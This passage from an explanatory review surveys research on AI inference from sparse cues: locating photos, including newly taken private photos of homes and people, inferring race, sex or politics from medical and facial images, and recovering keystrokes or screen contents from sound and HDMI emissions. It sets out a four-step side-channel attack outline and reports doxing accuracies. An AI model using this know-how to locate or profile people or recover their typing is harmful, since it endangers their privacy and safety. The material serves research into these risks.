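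Another reader, Torches Together, tried five photos. o3 found the exact French town square in one of them, but it took over 15 minutes, including five minutes on a partly hidden shop name that a person would have read at once. It placed a mountain landscape from Kyrgyzstan in Colorado, more than 6,000 km away. A third reader tried street photos from Siberia. Unless a flag or some Russian text was visible, o3 sometimes got the country wrong, and when it correctly identified Russia, its guess was usually thousands of kilometres off.

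Fermion noticed that most of the successes were photos of tourist destinations, and Alexander thought this was the best rule of thumb. He tested it with two more of his mountain photos. o3 correctly placed one on the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It failed on a close-up from Mount Olympus in Greece, and even given the full photo, it named Olympus only as its third guess.

The pattern probably has two causes. Popular places appear in more training photos, so a model learns to recognize them better. A photo is also more likely to come from a popular place, so guessing one works for a beach in Monterey and fails for a street in Siberia. Piper's success was therefore real, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would locate a photo of an ordinary street.

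A larger test gives a better idea of o3's typical accuracy. *The famous O3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* describes an experiment with 200 images from Wikimedia Commons, a British and Irish photo archive and iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings. With a plain prompt, o3's median error was 83 km. A quarter of its guesses were within 16 km and three-quarters within 222 km. A few very large misses raised the mean error to 441 km. All the photos were public, so o3 may have seen some in training, with captions that named the place.

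That experiment tested Piper's long prompt, which Alexander had also used. The prompt tells the model to list what it can see before interpreting it, to keep several candidates open and to try to disprove the leading one. On the 200 images, the prompt raised the median error to 102 km, although Piper believed that it greatly improved o3's guesses.

### Matches against skilled players

Sam Patterson's five-round match against o3 showed that the model could compete with a strong amateur. o3 identified the country in every round and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the correct location, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Patterson had also planted false GPS coordinates in the image files. In a round set in the coffee-growing Andes, the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok, but Willison reports that o3 detected the mismatch and based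 its guess on the scenery.

o3 had web access and used it in two of the rounds. In one, it looked up an Austrian taxi firm whose web address was visible on a car window. Patterson later repeated both rounds without web access and got nearly the same guesses. He was faster, though. He usually took less than two minutes, while o3 often took more than four.

Alexander didn't think the match settled how o3 compares with people. About half of the images contained a readable place name, and he could often get within 10 to 50 miles with no training. On a test that easy, the winner may just be whoever clicks closest to the exact spot. He also objected that Patterson hadn't used Piper's prompt, but that objection is weak because the prompt doesn't seem to help.

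The best human players are much better than Patterson. Trevor Rainbolt, a professional, can identify street scenes within seconds while talking about something else, and has located pictures that show little except blue sky. Outsiders can't tell how many failures he left out of his clips. Much of his skill comes from recognizing road markings, utility poles and roadside posts, and from knowing which Google car covered which region.

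Clues of that last kind exist only in Street View. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, Patterson explained that the image quality in India is distinctive enough to identify the country alone. In Nigeria and Tunisia, another car follows the camera car, and in Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the sky has visible rifts where the software joined the images badly. A player or model that has learned these quirks will score higher on Street View than on holiday photos.

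Kang suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on GeoGuessr-style tasks, since they are hard to do but easy to check. That would make its success less surprising and less general. Alexander found this plausible, but noted that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably had less of this training, did almost as well as the reasoning models on the DeepGuessr benchmark. On another benchmark, GeoBench, the best models roughly matched professional players, and one of Google's Gemini models beat o3.

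### Private photos that nobody had published

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested models on the kind of photo a stalker might use. To be sure no model had been trained on the images, they took 500 new ones with iPhones in six Californian areas, from Sacramento to San Diego. Some showed a recognisable person in a public place, some a private home and its surroundings, and some both. A few showed reflections in cars and glass, based on a case in which a stalker worked out where a Japanese singer lived from reflections in her eyes.

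The team asked 13 models for the address, and gave the same photos to 268 lay people recruited online. These people could search the web but had less than six months' experience of geolocation. The main measure was the share of photos placed within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres), because Californian privacy law treats any location that precise as sensitive personal information.

| | Photos answered | Within 564 m (share of all photos) | Median error when answered | Bits |
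|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 99% | 6.0% | 37 km | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 4.6 km | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 4.4 km | 16.3 |
| o3 | 81% | 14.7% | 5.5 km | 16.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 7.5% | 31 km | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 0.4 km | 3.9 |

The best models placed about three times as many photos within 564 metres as the lay people did, but they still failed on four photos out of five. When each model could give three addresses, the best result rose only to 22%, achieved by GPT-5.

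The median errors aren't directly comparable, because each covers only the photos that a model answered. GPT-4o has the smallest error in the table, but it also answered the fewest photos. It seems to have answered the easy ones and declined the rest. It could still get close on some of the photos it had declined. In the version of the test with three guesses, Luo and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason about the visual clues before answering. It then gave addresses for 94% of the photos it had previously declined, and for 12% of them one of the three guesses was within 564 metres.

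The last column comes from a score that combines how often a model answers with how close it gets. The paper multiplies the score by 100 and still calls the result bits, so it credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,702. That can't be right literally, because 47 bits are enough to single out one square metre of the Earth's land. Before the multiplication, the formula is:

bits = H + share answered × log₂(land area of Earth / (π × median error × mean error))

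Gemini 2.5 Pro has a median error of 4.63 km and a mean error of 14.75 km. Dividing Earth's land area by π × 4.63 × 14.75 gives about 694,000, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 19.4 bits. Multiplying by the 84.5% of photos the model answered gives 16.4 bits. The remaining 0.6 bits come from H, a term that depends only on how often the model answers. H reaches its maximum of one bit when a model declines half the time, although declining gives no information about where the photo is from.

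Gemini's lead over the lay people is thus about four bits, equivalent to searching an area one-fifteenth the size. Both totals sound large because they are measured relative to the whole planet. California has about 1/370 of the world's land, so just recognising the state provides 8.5 bits.

Photos of homes were harder to locate than photos of people in public. Averaged over the models, the share located to within 564 metres was 11 percentage points lower for photos of a private home without a person than for photos of a person in a public place, and another three points lower for photos showing both a home and a person. The share was only 3.5% for the reflections. The models mostly cited architecture, vegetation and regional style, but also licence plates, street signs and rubbish bins.

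### Against the world finalists

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared 23 models with the best human players. It used 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 grand finals of the GeoGuessr world championship and 80 other Street View locations that the team chose. A model could turn the camera, zoom in and move along the road, for up to 40 steps, but had no internet access. The team kept famous landmarks out of the opening views of its 80 locations.

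GeoGuessr gives up to 5,000 points for each guess. The game doesn't publish its scoring rule, but players and researchers have worked out that it is approximately:

S = 5000 × e^(−10d / 14,917)

Here *d* is the error in kilometres. An error of 1 km lowers the score by about three points, and the score halves with every additional 1,034 km. For an error of 207 km, 10 × 207 / 14,917 = 0.139, so the score is 5,000 × e^(−0.139), or about 4,352 points. An error of 70 km gives about 4,770.

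Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, averaged 4,352 points on the championship rounds, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. The scoring formula converts those averages to distances of 207 km and 70 km, but neither is an average error. Opus was usually much closer than 207 km. Its median score of 4,923 corresponds to a miss of about 23 km, and its median on the 80 other locations corresponds to about 5 km.

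Opus scored zero in two of the 42 rounds because it ran out of steps before answering. Without those two, its average rises to 4,570 and the gap to the finalists shrinks by about half, though the rounds may have been hard enough that an answer would also have scored badly.

Both sides had advantages in this comparison. The finalists had one minute per round, while Opus could take up to 40 steps and used about 13 on average. But the finalists could place their guess on a map, while Opus had to state the coordinates from memory. Taking the better of two guesses in each round also set a higher standard than any single player would. The result therefore suggests only that the best of these models was somewhat worse than a world finalist, even with more time.

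Most of the other models did far worse, largely because they often failed to answer. Across all 23 models, nearly half of the championship rounds scored zero. Claude Fable 5 gave no scoring answer in 18 of the 42 rounds, mostly because it kept exploring until its steps ran out. In the other 24, it averaged 4,937 points, equivalent to an error of 19 km and better than the finalists' average. But those may have been mainly the easier rounds, so this doesn't show that it would beat the finalists on all 42. Any guess earns some points under this scoring rule, so a model gains nothing by declining to guess.

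These models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models used in the authorship tests. A newer model would be ahead of the finalists if it answered every round as well as Fable 5 answered the 24 it answered.

### Had the models seen the rounds before?

The championship finals were broadcast publicly, so a model could have learned the answers in training. To check for this, Mao and colleagues used 80 locations of their own that had never appeared in a broadcast. If training on the broadcasts had inflated the championship scores, models should have done worse on these locations, but 19 of the 23 did better. The two sets also ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, so no model gained an unusual advantage from the broadcasts.

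The check isn't conclusive, because the 80 locations may be easier, which could hide a small effect. It also doesn't address whether models trained on Street View images or captioned photos of the same places. A geolocation model should learn what a region looks like from such images, but recalling a particular image is a different skill, and the check can't distinguish the two.

### How much of the scene does a model need?

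Mao and colleagues repeated the test with 13 of the models while limiting what they could see or changing what they could do. These are the championship results for Claude Opus 4.8, again with scores converted to distances:

| Condition | Score | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 40 steps | 4,352 | 207 km |
| 80 steps | 4,594 | 126 km |
| No movement along the road | 4,646 | 110 km |
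| Only the top half of every view | 4,368 | 202 km |
| Only the bottom half of every view | 4,369 | 201 km |
| With web search | 4,551 | 140 km |
| Better of two finalists | 4,770 | 70 km |

With only 42 rounds, chance could account for a difference of a hundred points or more between rows. None of the restrictions visibly lowered Opus's scores. It scored well from a single panorama, and in a typical round without movement it looked at only 31% of the full sphere around the camera. It never tilted the camera up or down, but most useful cues, such as signs, road markings, plants and buildings, are near the horizon.

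Removing movement helped most of the other models too, because it stopped them from wasting steps. This fits an analysis of failed rounds by four weaker models. About 80% of those failures involved poor navigation or planning, such as a model losing track of where it had been, and only about 15% involved misreading the scene.

Cutting the views in half hurt weaker models far more than Opus. Averaged over both halves and both sets of locations, Opus kept 98% of its normal score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. Gemini's drop may reflect a lack of steps rather than poorer recognition, since many models tilted the camera to look for the missing half and ran out of steps. Even with full views, Gemini rarely answered in time, but its few answers were accurate, averaging the equivalent of 4 km from the true location on the championship rounds.

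Web search improved the championship scores of 7 of the 13 models, but it improved only 4 models' scores on the other locations. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score with search because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash used its steps on searches and scored zero in every championship round. A strong model evidently doesn't need search to locate a street scene, which is some evidence that it relies on stored knowledge.

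### From the country to the street

Getting from the right region to the right street takes more information than finding the region. Narrowing a photo's location from all the land on Earth to within 200 km of where it was taken takes about 10 bits. Narrowing it to within 200 metres takes about 20 more, because the area is a million times smaller.

The cues for identifying a country or region also differ from those for identifying a street. Road markings may be the same throughout a country, and a script or type of tree can cover a whole region, so these cues can appear many times in a model's training data. A street may have nothing distinctive except its name on a sign. If the sign isn't visible, the model has to have memorized that particular place.

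Three studies have measured the drop. Mao and colleagues asked models to name the country, state, city or street around a starting point where useful cues were nearby. *ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,207 street views from near the centres of the world's thousand largest cities. *Learning to Wander* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used about a thousand locations that AI models had proposed.

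| Study | Model | Country | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 42% | 27% |
| Xue and colleagues, single view | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 49% | 5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 78% | 50% |

All three show the same drop, but their street-level results differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the street ten times as often in Zheng and colleagues' test as in Xue and colleagues'. The choice of locations probably explains much of this difference, because a model that proposes a location will tend to pick one it knows something about, and other models are likely to know it too. Some of the questions in Zheng and colleagues' test were also multiple choice. The 27% for Opus represents three correct answers out of only 11 street questions.

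Xue and colleagues found that letting models turn the camera and zoom in helped them a little to identify the street. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 6.4%, and the best result by any model was 8.8%. The models couldn't move along the road, so a sign around the corner would still have been out of sight.

### Street scenes and the photos people post

A model's accuracy depends at least as much on the photos as on the model. Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of images. GPT-4.1, the best overall, placed 61% of photos resembling social media posts within 1 km, but only 23% and 19% of the photos in two sets from Flickr. On 500 street views from around the world, many of them rural, it placed only 12% within 100 km, let alone 1 km.

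About 85% of the social-media-like photos contain readable text. A model that reads a restaurant's name and knows its address could help a stalker, but it hasn't inferred much from sparse cues. Many of the Reddit users in Staab and colleagues' test similarly gave the answer away by nearly stating it. The full set has 1,000 photos, but all 25 models scored whole percentages, which suggests that the team used only 100 of them. The 61% figure would then also have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

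Street scenes vary in difficulty too. GPT-4o placed 6% of Grainge and colleagues' street views within 100 km of the true location, but 64% of Xue and colleagues' within 25 km. Xue and colleagues' images were all taken within 5 km of the centre of a large city, so naming the right city was enough. Picking one city out of a thousand takes at most ten bits of information, whereas a rural road can be almost anywhere.

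Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, using newly taken photos of people and homes. It placed 14% of all the photos within 564 metres, and its median error on the ones it answered was 6 km. The two tests used different distance limits, but GPT-4.1 placed most of the photos in the other test within 1 km, so this set was clearly harder. A photo taken outside a named café may therefore reveal exactly where someone was, while one taken in their back garden more often reveals only the city, unless a house number or street sign is visible.

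## What else can models read from images of people and bodies?

Besides location, a model can find hints about a person's job, relationships or politics in photos of rooms and faces. Medicine provides the clearest examples of models detecting what experts can't.

### Age, sex and smoking from the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to check for disease. Experts had not thought these photos contained measurable signs of a patient's age, sex or smoking. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks at Google on retinal photos from 284,335 patients and tested them on photos from other patients, including 12,026 from Britain.

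Most studies of this kind report accuracy as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person who has a trait than to a random person who doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Trait | Networks, British patients | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Smoking | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | off by 3.3 years on average | 7.1 years |
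| Systolic blood pressure | off by 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
| Body mass index (BMI) | off by 3.3 points | 3.6 points |

For the last three rows, the baseline is the error from giving every patient the average value. The networks were excellent at predicting sex and good at predicting age, but for BMI they barely beat guessing the average. They predicted sex just as well in a second group of 999 mostly Hispanic patients, whereas the British group was 90% white. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) later reported similar results, with AUCs of up to 0.95 for sex and 0.69 for smoking.

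In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) built an image generator that could alter one feature of a photo at a time, to find out which features such networks use. They looked for the alterations that most changed a network's prediction and showed them to a panel of experts. Wider veins made the network more likely to predict a smoker, and narrower arteries made it more likely to predict high blood pressure, both links that doctors already knew about.

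The network's predictions of sex were the most accurate of these, but experts understand them least. The network was more likely to predict a man when the blood vessels behind the retina were more visible, the opposite of what earlier research suggested. The panel suspected a quirk of the dataset, such as a different rate of short-sightedness among its men and women.

### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, reaching AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Networks trained on one hospital's X-rays still scored 0.96 to 0.98 on another's. Other networks could predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck or hand.

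AI models can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists had generally assumed was almost impossible. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption by showing three radiologists 480 chest X-rays from a balanced mix of patients. The radiologists identified sex fairly well but did barely better than chance on race. A simple classifier using the internal features of an existing diagnostic model reached an AUC of 0.78 in identifying Black patients.

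Gichoya and colleagues tried to explain the result by testing possible cues separately and by damaging the images. These AUCs are mainly for identifying Black patients:

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| BMI alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.65 |
| X-ray without its brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
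| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

When the researchers filtered out the coarse structure and left only fine detail, the networks still predicted race well, even though the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the images were X-rays. One-ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole, and even with images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, the networks predicted race better than chance.

These tests show that no single cue is necessary, but they don't show which cues the networks use. If bone, soft tissue and overall contrast contain overlapping information about race, removing any one of them will leave the score high. The bone test was also imperfect because the researchers couldn't check whether some bone was still visible. Diagnoses may also matter more than the table suggests, since the AUC fell to 0.75 when the networks trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases.

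Later work found several partial explanations. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each image to the share of pixels at each shade of grey, which removed all its structure. From those proportions alone, a model could distinguish Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.77. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in average brightness, so the information must be in how the shades are distributed.

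Lang and colleagues found that a network was more likely to predict that a patient was Black when the bones in an X-ray were more prominent, and less likely when the collarbones looked higher. Collarbones tend to look higher in the portable X-rays that hospitals take at the bedside, and White patients made up a larger share of those images in the training data. Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that how hospitals took images didn't depend on race in two of their datasets, but this example shows that such an assumption can be wrong.

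*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) also lists patients' position during the X-ray as a major contributor, citing earlier work. *RadDiff* (2026) goes further and concludes that the predictions are "largely driven by non-biological confounders". That fits much of the evidence, but *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) still describes the exact mechanism as unclear. The grey-level counts are the strongest partial explanation, but predictions based on them score well below 0.97.

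A network that can learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a small add-on to predict race from the internal features of a network that had learned only to diagnose, and its AUC was just 0.64. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on another hospital's images, and diagnosis was almost as accurate as before.

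Ma and colleagues test directly whether a diagnostic model uses features linked to race. They generate versions of an X-ray that differ only in those features, then check whether the diagnosis changes. On real X-rays, the test flagged about 96% of strongly biased models, but also about 15% of the least biased ones.

### Rooms, belongings and photo albums

Everyday photos contain cues that people can recognize but few would bother to look for. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected photos from Reddit, most of which showed no person. In one of their examples, a football team's logo on a dorm room wall suggests the occupant is from Wisconsin. In another, a tax form in a kitchen points to Colorado.

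GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, correctly inferred 77.6% of 554 labeled traits from a set of photos. Its accuracy was 76.4% on photos that showed no part of a person. By trait, it was 94.5% for sex, 87% for home location, 77% for occupation, 74% for age and 46% for income. GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes at a cost of $12, while the researchers took about 40 hours, worth $1,400, to label it.

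The researchers labeled each photo with what they could infer from it, then dropped any label that the user's last 100 comments contradicted. As in the earlier Reddit test on text, the set leaves out traits they could not infer, and some labels may be wrong. The location score is also generous because it required only the right country. GPT-4V matched the full detail of the label, such as the state or city, only 58% of the time. Letting it zoom in on parts of the photo raised this to 65%.

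Labellers had to search the web for 133 of the labels, and all but four of those were about location. The results for other traits therefore mostly measure how well a model notices what a careful viewer could work out without searching. When nobody is in the picture, a model has to guess sex from belongings, so it will tend to be wrong about people whose belongings are atypical for their sex. Google's Gemini Pro scored only 52% on sex, often because it answered that a photo without a person couldn't reveal it.

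Later research moved from single photos to whole albums. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced PAPI, a test with thousands of labelled photos, and HolmesEye, an agent that looks for cues within each photo and connections between them. HolmesEye tries to infer traits that one picture rarely shows, such as a person's health or psychology, and was significantly more accurate than earlier methods. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) reviews similar work and finds that combining several images allows increasingly detailed profiles.

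An album gives a model more cues to combine than a single photo and shows which things recur. The model can then infer that a kitchen in 40 photos is probably at home and that a beach in only one was probably a holiday destination.

### Politics and sexual orientation from faces

The most disputed inferences come from faces. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile photos of about 1.1 million people from a dating site and Facebook. An existing face recognition network turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a simple statistical model learned to separate liberals from conservatives from these numbers.

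Given one liberal and one conservative from the American dating site, the model correctly identified which was which 72% of the time. People get about 55% on similar tasks, and a 100-question personality test reached 66%. Part of the model's success came from visible demographics, since older people, men and white people in the US are more often conservative. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points.

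Kosinski cites an accuracy of 76% for algorithms and 56% for people in identifying sexual orientation, based on earlier research that included a study he did with Yilun Wang.

These percentages are AUCs, so they measure how often the model picks the right person from a pair in which exactly one has the trait. Real decisions are about one person at a time, which is harder. If liberals and conservatives are equally numerous and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, 72% on pairs means about 66% on individuals. Kosinski also left out the roughly half of dating site users who called themselves centrists, chose another label or didn't know, but a model used on the public would have to label them too.

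The problem is much worse for rare traits. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 are gay, and that a model scores 76% on pairs. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold that flags half of the gay people also flags 16% of the others. It would flag 25 people correctly and about 150 wrongly, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Even with a threshold so strict that it missed 98% of the gay people, slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong.

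### Is it the face or the photo?

Critics argue that such models pick up how people present themselves and take photos, not the shape of their faces. People choose their own profile pictures, and groups may differ in grooming, expression, camera angle and image quality. When Kosinski tested some of these features, head position alone predicted politics with 58% accuracy, expression with 57%, and glasses or facial hair with 51% to 52%. Together they reached 59%, well below the 73% that the full model achieved on the same Facebook photos. But he acknowledged that better measurements of such features might account for the whole effect.

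*A Replication Study* (2019) ran similar checks for sexual orientation. Head position did not correlate with orientation in that data. The model still had an AUC of 0.68 when half the men in each group had facial hair, and 0.66 when half wore glasses. Each check balanced only one feature, so other differences in grooming could still have contributed. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* raised the more basic problem that no study had used heat maps to check which parts of the photos drove the political predictions.

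Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) answered many of these objections in a controlled follow-up, *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*. They used laboratory photos of 591 people, mostly young and liberal. Everyone wore a black T-shirt, removed jewellery and make-up, shaved off any facial hair, pulled back their hair and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. A heat map showed that hair and background played almost no role in the predictions.

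After the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with people's stated politics, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. This result from controlled photos was much weaker than the earlier study's 72%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.38 by the paper's conversion. Self-presentation probably explains some of the difference, but the model also had far fewer faces to learn from.

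The paper provides only weak evidence that people can do the same. A single rater's correlation was 0.02, which is no better than chance. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.21 for human raters, but this is for the average judgment of 11 raters per face, on only 145 faces, and it was the highest of 15 results for different numbers of raters.

Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, the one facial measurement that stood out. Its correlation with politics was only 0.14, and the study can't show what causes the link. Kosinski and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including genes, diet and how others treat people based on their looks.

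### Telling a signal from a shortcut

A model can predict a trait because the trait leaves a mark on the body, which should also appear in other images of the same body part. It can also succeed because the images of one group differ in how they were made or collected. Such a difference, called a *shortcut*, may exist only in one dataset. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that seemed to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital an image came from. Recognizing the hospital is enough to score well if one hospital treats many more pneumonia patients than another.

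Lang and colleagues found that adding eyeliner to photos of the outside of the eye made a network more likely to predict low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The network was using eyeliner as a shortcut, since women of reproductive age are more likely to have low haemoglobin and probably also more likely to wear eyeliner.

The basic test is to run the same model on images from somewhere else, where the shortcut is likely to disappear. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* did this with ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex remained accurate at other hospitals, which fits known differences in the heart by age and sex. Predictions of race were less accurate initially and didn't generalize well to other hospitals. Further experiments suggested that they depended on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

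The X-ray networks passed this test for race, but the test can't detect a shortcut that hospitals share. If many hospitals take bedside X-rays of one group more often, the same shortcut will work in all of them. Researchers need a second test to rule that out. They can hold the suspected shortcut constant, for example by comparing only X-rays taken from the same position. They can also change only the suspected shortcut and see whether the prediction changes, as Lang and colleagues did.

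In Kosinski's follow-up, the researchers held grooming, pose and image quality constant in laboratory photos, trained a model on them, and then ran it on official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with the politics of the politicians' parties. The link between faces and politics therefore seems to extend beyond one set of photos, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation among the politicians.

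## What can deep learning recover from sound, electromagnetic emissions and network traffic?

Computers give off traces of what they are doing, known as side channels. Keys click, video cables emit weak radio waves, and encrypted messages travel in packets whose size and timing anyone on the network can record. People can rarely interpret these traces by listening or looking, but a neural network can learn which traces go with which data.

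Most of these attacks have four steps:

1. Record traces of known data, such as the sound of each key on a keyboard.
2. Train a classifier to predict the data from the trace.
3. Record a trace from the victim and run the classifier on it.
4. If the result is text, have a language model correct the errors.

The first step often needs thousands of labelled recordings, sometimes from the victim's own device, while the third may need very little data, such as a third of a second of sound. An attack can therefore seem to work from a sparse cue when the attacker has already observed a great deal.

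### The sound of typing

Each key sounds slightly different, partly because it makes the casing vibrate from a different place. In 2004 Dmitri Asonov and Rakesh Agrawal published what researchers usually cite as the first attack on a keyboard by sound. Their method worked on the bulky plastic keyboards of the time, a cash machine keypad, a corded telephone and two keys of a laptop. In *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*, Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023) recount that two later teams failed to reproduce the 2004 results with neural networks. Harrison's team then succeeded on a whole set of laptop keys with a newer kind of network.

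Harrison and colleagues trained a network designed for image recognition to identify keys on a single MacBook Pro from the sound of each press. They pressed each of 36 keys (the letters and digits) 25 times, recorded the presses with a phone 17 cm away, and turned each one into an image showing how loud each frequency was at each moment. The network identified the right key for 95% of the 180 presses held back for testing, and five of its nine errors were neighbouring keys. With a second set of presses, recorded through the video-calling program Zoom, its accuracy was 93%.

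Identifying one of 36 equally likely keys takes 5.2 bits of information, and the network usually did it from a third of a second of sound. The cue was therefore sparse, and the training set of 900 presses was small. But this test was much easier than reading a stranger's typing. The team recorded 25 consecutive presses of each key in a separate file, then drew the test presses at random from the same files as the training presses. Anything peculiar to one file, such as a background hum, could help identify the key, much as bedside X-rays helped a network predict race.

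The Zoom result also seems fragile. With the same training settings, validation accuracy was 96% when the team split the keystrokes at random, but 44% when the split represented every key equally. And the typist was alone in the Zoom meeting, so the sound didn't have to reach anyone else's computer.

### New keyboards and typists

A model trained on one laptop may do badly on another. Harrison and colleagues cite a 2021 attack whose accuracy fell from about 91% to 72% with unfamiliar typists and keyboards. To study the problem, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DECKER*, recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards. Maurya (2026), in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, a thesis based on the same recordings, gives the share of keystrokes that each model identified:

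| Model | Keyboards heard in training | New keyboards |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard models | 88.5%–95.3% | 47.9%–58.1% |
| Best combination of two of them | 97.3% | 66.2% |
| DECKER | 98.9% | 81.3% |

These differences matter for passwords. If errors are independent, an attacker who reads 95% of keys correctly will get all of a ten-character password right 60% of the time. At 81% accuracy, this falls to about 13%, and at 58% to less than 1%.

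The standard models failed because they had learned to recognize the keyboard along with the key. Each keyboard's casing alters the sound differently, and using those differences improves accuracy only on keyboards in the training data. DECKER, the team's own method, discourages this shortcut. One component filters out the keyboard's resonance, and another distorts the recordings to imitate unrecorded keyboards. During training, a second network learns to identify the keyboard from the main network's internal features, while the main network learns to prevent this. A further component makes the features for the same key more similar across keyboards.

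The filter contributed most. Without it, accuracy on new keyboards was only 63.7%. The filter also reduced how often a simple classifier could identify the keyboard from DECKER's internal features, from 94.2% to 21.7%. Guessing among 37 keyboards would score about 3%, so the features still contain some information about which keyboard was used.

An attacker using a method like this needs no earlier recording of the victim's keyboard, so the cue from the victim is sparse. The model, however, was trained on many other people's typing.

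One standard model's accuracy also fell, from 94.8% to 60.4%, on typists who weren't in its training data, although some of them may also have used keyboards that were new to the model. Typing style matters too. Harrison and colleagues mention an older study in which touch typing reduced recognition from 64% to 40%.

The main tests also gave the models the exact time of each keystroke, which a real attacker would have to work out from the sound. DECKER's accuracy on new keyboards fell from 81.3% to 69.6% when Maurya shifted those times at random by up to 30 milliseconds, and to 71.2% when Maurya instead added five false keystrokes for every 100 real ones. DECKER kept most of its accuracy in new surroundings, but Maurya lists strong, overlapping noise as an open problem. The compression used in internet calls also reduced accuracy substantially, whereas the model Harrison and colleagues tested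 lost only two percentage points with Zoom.

A language model can correct some of the errors. *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* (2025) applied this approach to noisy recordings. In Maurya's tests, DECKER gave its five most likely keys for each keystroke and GPT-4 chose among them, which raised the share of sentences recovered without error from 42.6% to 72.8%. Language models also helped recover passwords that people make up, but hardly helped with random ones.

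Both sentence figures warrant caution. If DECKER's errors were spread evenly, it would recover even a ten-character sentence perfectly only 13% of the time, so the errors probably cluster in certain recordings. All the participants also typed the same paragraph, which opens with the sentence about the quick brown fox jumping over the lazy dog. Language models have memorized that sentence, so they may help less with private text.

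### Text on a screen

A video cable sends each pixel as a rapid series of voltage changes along pairs of wires. The wires in each pair carry opposite signals that should cancel out, but small mismatches leave a faint radio signal. Wim van Eck publicly demonstrated in the 1980s that such signals can reveal what is on a monitor. Signals from modern digital cables are harder to interpret because the encoding of each colour value is more complicated.

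In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reconstruct what is on a screen from the radio signal that leaks from its HDMI cable. Affordable radio receivers are too slow to capture every bit. At full HD resolution, the team's receiver could take at most one sample for every three pixels, and each sample mixed several tens of encoded bits. This loses information, so nobody can work out the exact bits from the samples. The network instead produces a likely image of the screen, based on what it learned about how text and web pages look.

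The team measured the *character error rate* by running text-recognition software on the original and recovered images and comparing the results. These are the averages for 300 real captures:

| Method | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier software without a neural network | 92.2% |
| Network trained on simulated signals only | 49.4%–55.2% |
| Network trained on 882 real captures | 35.3% |
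| Network trained on simulated signals, then the real captures | 29.8% |

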